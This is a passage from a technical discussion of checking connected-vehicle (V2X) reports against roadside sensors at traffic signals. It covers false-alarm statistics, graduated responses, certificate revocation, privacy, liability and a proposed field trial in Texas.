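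| Alarms required in a row | Attacks caught | Genuine alarms if errors are independent | Genuine alarms if errors persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 738 | 1 in 738 |
| 2 | 90% | 1 in 55 | 1 in 389 |
| 3 | 86% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 205 |
| 4 | 81% | 3 in 4 | 1 in 108 |

Errors on a real road often persist. A truck parked in front of a camera blocks it for many checks in a row, and a driver waiting to merge into a queue can look suspicious until a gap opens. Spacing the checks further apart makes their errors more independent, but delays the response.

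Repeating a check can't reveal a permanent fault, so the authority would have to compare each site's results with its past results and with those from neighbouring sites. If many vehicles fail the check at one intersection and pass it at the next, the sensor at the first intersection is probably faulty.

Matching alarms from different intersections are better evidence than repeated alarms from one, because a truck blocking one intersection's camera is unlikely to block another's. If the errors at two sites are independent, the chance that an alarm is genuine rises to the same one in 55. But some causes can produce errors at several sites at once. Heavy rain or a faulty software update can affect a whole district, and tall buildings can disturb satellite reception all along a street.

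A car with a broken satellite receiver also carries its error from one intersection to the next, so both sites would correctly flag its data as false even though nobody is attacking. This method does not help against someone who parks beside one intersection and sends false messages only there.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How strong the evidence must be depends on what a mistake costs. If one alarm in 738 is genuine, a response pays off on average only when an unanswered attack costs more than 737 times as much as a needless response. If one in five is genuine, the ratio drops to four. An authority could therefore start with responses that are cheap and easy to undo:

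| Response | Who decides | Suggested evidence | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one report out of a signal plan | Signal software | One alarm | The next plan starts afresh |
| Correct the queue estimate | Signal software, within limits the authority sets | Two or three alarms in a row | The sources agree again |
| Tag the vehicle | Road authority | Alarms at separate sites | A clean check elsewhere, or a time limit |
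| Revoke the device's certificates | Certificate system | An investigation by people | Repair and reinstatement |

Even the first response, leaving out a suspect car's report, needs a limit, because leaving out an accurate report can make the queue estimate far too short. The software could replace the report with a camera or coil reading where one exists, and otherwise leave the plan unchanged.

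A road authority can use the same error rates to decide when to clear a tagged driver. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 14 (0.95/0.07), and each clean check divides them by about 19 (0.93/0.05), so one independent clean check more than cancels one alarm. An attacker could get cleared by sending accurate data at the next intersection, but would at least have to stop the attack there.

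A driver whose certificates have been wrongly revoked is harder to help, because the driver may not notice that other devices are ignoring the car's messages. The carmaker or fleet operator would have to detect this, tell the owner and arrange for someone to inspect the receiver. The authority should keep the sensor record until that process ends, or nobody will be able to establish whether the car or the roadside equipment was wrong.

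### Reporting a device to the certificate system

Misbehaviour reporting and revocation are two of the four main functions in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, along with enrolling devices and issuing certificates. In SANDAG's *CCMS Misbehavior Reporting and Action Functional Area*, part of the San Diego region's plan for its transport systems, a centre analyses each report, investigates if necessary and identifies the device responsible. The centre also looks for systemic problems, which could include a fault shared by one model of car. If the evidence justifies revocation, it passes the details to the part of the system that revokes or blacklists devices.

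Roadside units can take part in this process. INTEGRITY Security Services (2020), a company that runs such a service, announced a test at a federal research centre in which vehicle and roadside units detected and reported misbehaviour. The units then received a revocation list that barred the offending device.

USDOT notes that several commercial providers now issue certificates in the United States. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) points out that these providers have no common certificate policy there or in Canada. A road authority that buys certificates from one provider may therefore have to report a car whose certificates come from another, and the two may disagree about what counts as proof.

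Europe has a standard for misbehaviour reports, published by ETSI, its telecommunications standards body. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023) specifies how trusted vehicles and roadside stations report what they detect to a central Misbehaviour Authority. ETSI published a revised version, *TS 103 759* (2026), in January. The European system has excluded vehicles mainly by refusing them new certificates, so an excluded vehicle can keep using the certificates it already holds until they expire.

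5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) calls for proportionate responses, from software updates to restrictions on certificates, but notes that no standard determines which response fits which offence. One of the milder measures it lists is a pause in issuing certificates, with provision for reinstatement. The effect of a pause depends on how many certificates the device already holds. USDOT suggests downloading three years' worth in advance to avoid problems with expiry, and a device that had done so could keep using them for up to three years after a pause began.

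Reports based on roadside sensors are also difficult to tie to a particular device, because cameras and coils cannot read certificates. To show that a device sent false data, the authority has to match its reported position to a vehicle on the road, but that position may itself be false. The evidence is most convincing when a message reports a car in full view of a camera and the camera shows an empty lane.

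The roadside unit would also need to send, with its verdict, the evidence an investigator would want: the original message, the sensor reading, the time stamps and the sensor's recent fault record. A coil's reading could go into a report signed by the roadside unit.

The travel times in the queue check may come from a phone app, which has no V2X certificate to revoke. The authority would then have to ask the app's operator to block the account, and would depend on the operator's rules for evidence and appeals.

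### Following a tagged vehicle without tracking everyone

Checking a vehicle at several intersections conflicts with the purpose of pseudonyms. According to ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport, the policy for the American certificate system divides functions among separate bodies to prevent any one of them from tracking vehicles. A road authority that linked a car's successive certificates by comparing camera images could undo that protection without breaking the encryption.

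At these false-alarm rates, an authority that covered 100 intersections and tagged a vehicle after one alarm would wrongly tag vehicles about 14,000 times a day and tag a genuine attacker about 19 times. If it required three alarms in a row and errors were independent, it would make about 69 wrong tags and 17 correct ones a day. Three alarms would therefore be a much stronger reason to follow a vehicle, though most of the people followed would still be innocent.

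The misbehaviour authority could do the linking instead. Each intersection would send it a signed report containing only the certificate and the evidence. If several reports were about the same device, the misbehaviour authority could act without telling the road authority where the car had been. This would suit revocation better than live tagging, because a car might pass several intersections before an answer came back.

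For live checks, a tag could apply only to the certificate a car is using and disappear when the car changes certificates. A computer in the roadside cabinet could also compare the positions there and delete the images of vehicles that pass the check. European authorities would have particular reason to limit what they keep, because EU law treats data they can link to a person as personal data, even under a pseudonym.

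### Responsibility and upkeep

A wrong correction at a traffic signal mainly causes delay, but a wrong correction to a car's position could put the car in the wrong lane. An authority would therefore take on much more responsibility if it promised that its roadside units could override a car's own navigation. It could instead publish the benchmark and its uncertainty, and let the carmaker decide whether to reset the car's navigation filter. Each party's role would then be clearer, though a court might still divide the blame if the roadside coordinates were wrong.

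USDOT lists liability among the issues V2X deployments still have to address. Contracts should at least settle who approves software changes, who sets the alarm threshold and who can switch the correction off. For each correction, the system should record both original estimates, the corrected value and the software version. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a long queue resulted from an attack, a faulty coil or the defence itself.

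USDOT warns that large log files and expired certificates have interfered with V2X messages in existing deployments, and suggests checking certificates every week. If a roadside unit's certificate expired, cars would ignore its messages and the position check would have no benchmark. Storing years of certificates on the unit avoids this, but a thief could then use them until the certificate system revoked the unit.

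USDOT's *Align Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Deployments with Transportation Systems Management and Operations (TSMO) Objectives* (2026), based on a meeting of American agencies, recommends dedicated staff, clear responsibility for maintenance and a budget for replacing equipment. It also advises starting with a few intersections or one fleet of vehicles. Staff responsible for a data check would need to understand both traffic signals and computer security, because a worn coil and an intruder can trigger the same alarm.

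### Whether anyone runs such a check today

Published accounts of American V2X projects describe warnings, signal priority and preemption, but no routine comparison of vehicle reports with roadside sensor data to detect falsified reports. USDOT's 2026 recommendation to use infrastructure as an independent check comes from university research. Another study, *Security Defense of Transportation Networks Against Cyberattacks* (2026), used vehicle paths that cameras had recorded on Interstate 24 to detect abnormal lane changes, but the attacks were simulated.

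Some of the infrastructure for a check exists. Georgia DOT's *GDOT ATCMTD Final Report* describes roadside units that the department installed at signalised intersections and connected to its existing network. This saves money, but an authority that wanted to use the unit and the coil as independent sources of data would need to connect them separately.

### A field trial

The most useful trial would run the checks on live traffic without letting them control the signals at first. Texas is a good place for it. USDOT's *ITS JPO at 2026 ITS America Conference & Expo* (2026) describes a test track at Texas A&M's RELLIS campus, roadside units at working intersections in Houston, and test vehicles. College Station's 49 equipped buses would also be useful, because they pass the same intersections every day and their operator knows which bus is which. Researchers could use them to study tagging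 without following private drivers.

The trial would need at least three neighbouring intersections, each with a camera and an upstream coil. The camera and coil at one intersection should have separate connections. Drones or temporary cameras could record the true queues, and some test cars would need a position reference that doesn't use satellites, such as laser tracking from the roadside. The trial should include ordinary cars as well as the buses, because buses stop and accelerate differently.

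For the first few months, the researchers would stage no attacks. They would measure how often honest vehicles cause alarms and, above all, how often one false alarm follows another, since that determines whether repeating a check helps rule out false alarms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than one check in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent, attack-free checks with no false alarms. That would take about 15 days at one intersection if successive checks were independent, and much longer if they weren't. A simulation with no false alarms in 100 attack-free snapshots would still be compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent.

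A separate team would then falsify a copy of the data stream at times unknown to the people running the check. The signals would keep using the original data, so drivers would face no added risk. About 200 attacks would be enough to measure a detection rate of 95 per cent to within 3 percentage points. The attacks should include small changes designed to evade the check, several false cars at once, and false readings from the coil or camera. The team should also disconnect sensors without warning to test whether the operators can tell a fault from an attack.

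Tests with counterfeit satellite signals need different precautions, because broadcasting the signals could give nearby aircraft and road users false positions. The researchers could feed the signals into a receiver by cable on the test track, or take the roadside units to an authorised exercise such as Jammertest. On the track, they could also let the check control real traffic lights to measure how much delay a wrong correction causes.

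Besides detection and false alarms, the trial should measure the largest position error between roadside units, the error in queue length, and total delay. It should also count wrongly tagged vehicles, the time needed to clear each one, and the hours staff spend on alarms. The authority should compare all of these results with those from the simplest alternative, a signal that uses only its coils. If that signal performs just as well, the authority can control that intersection without vehicle reports.
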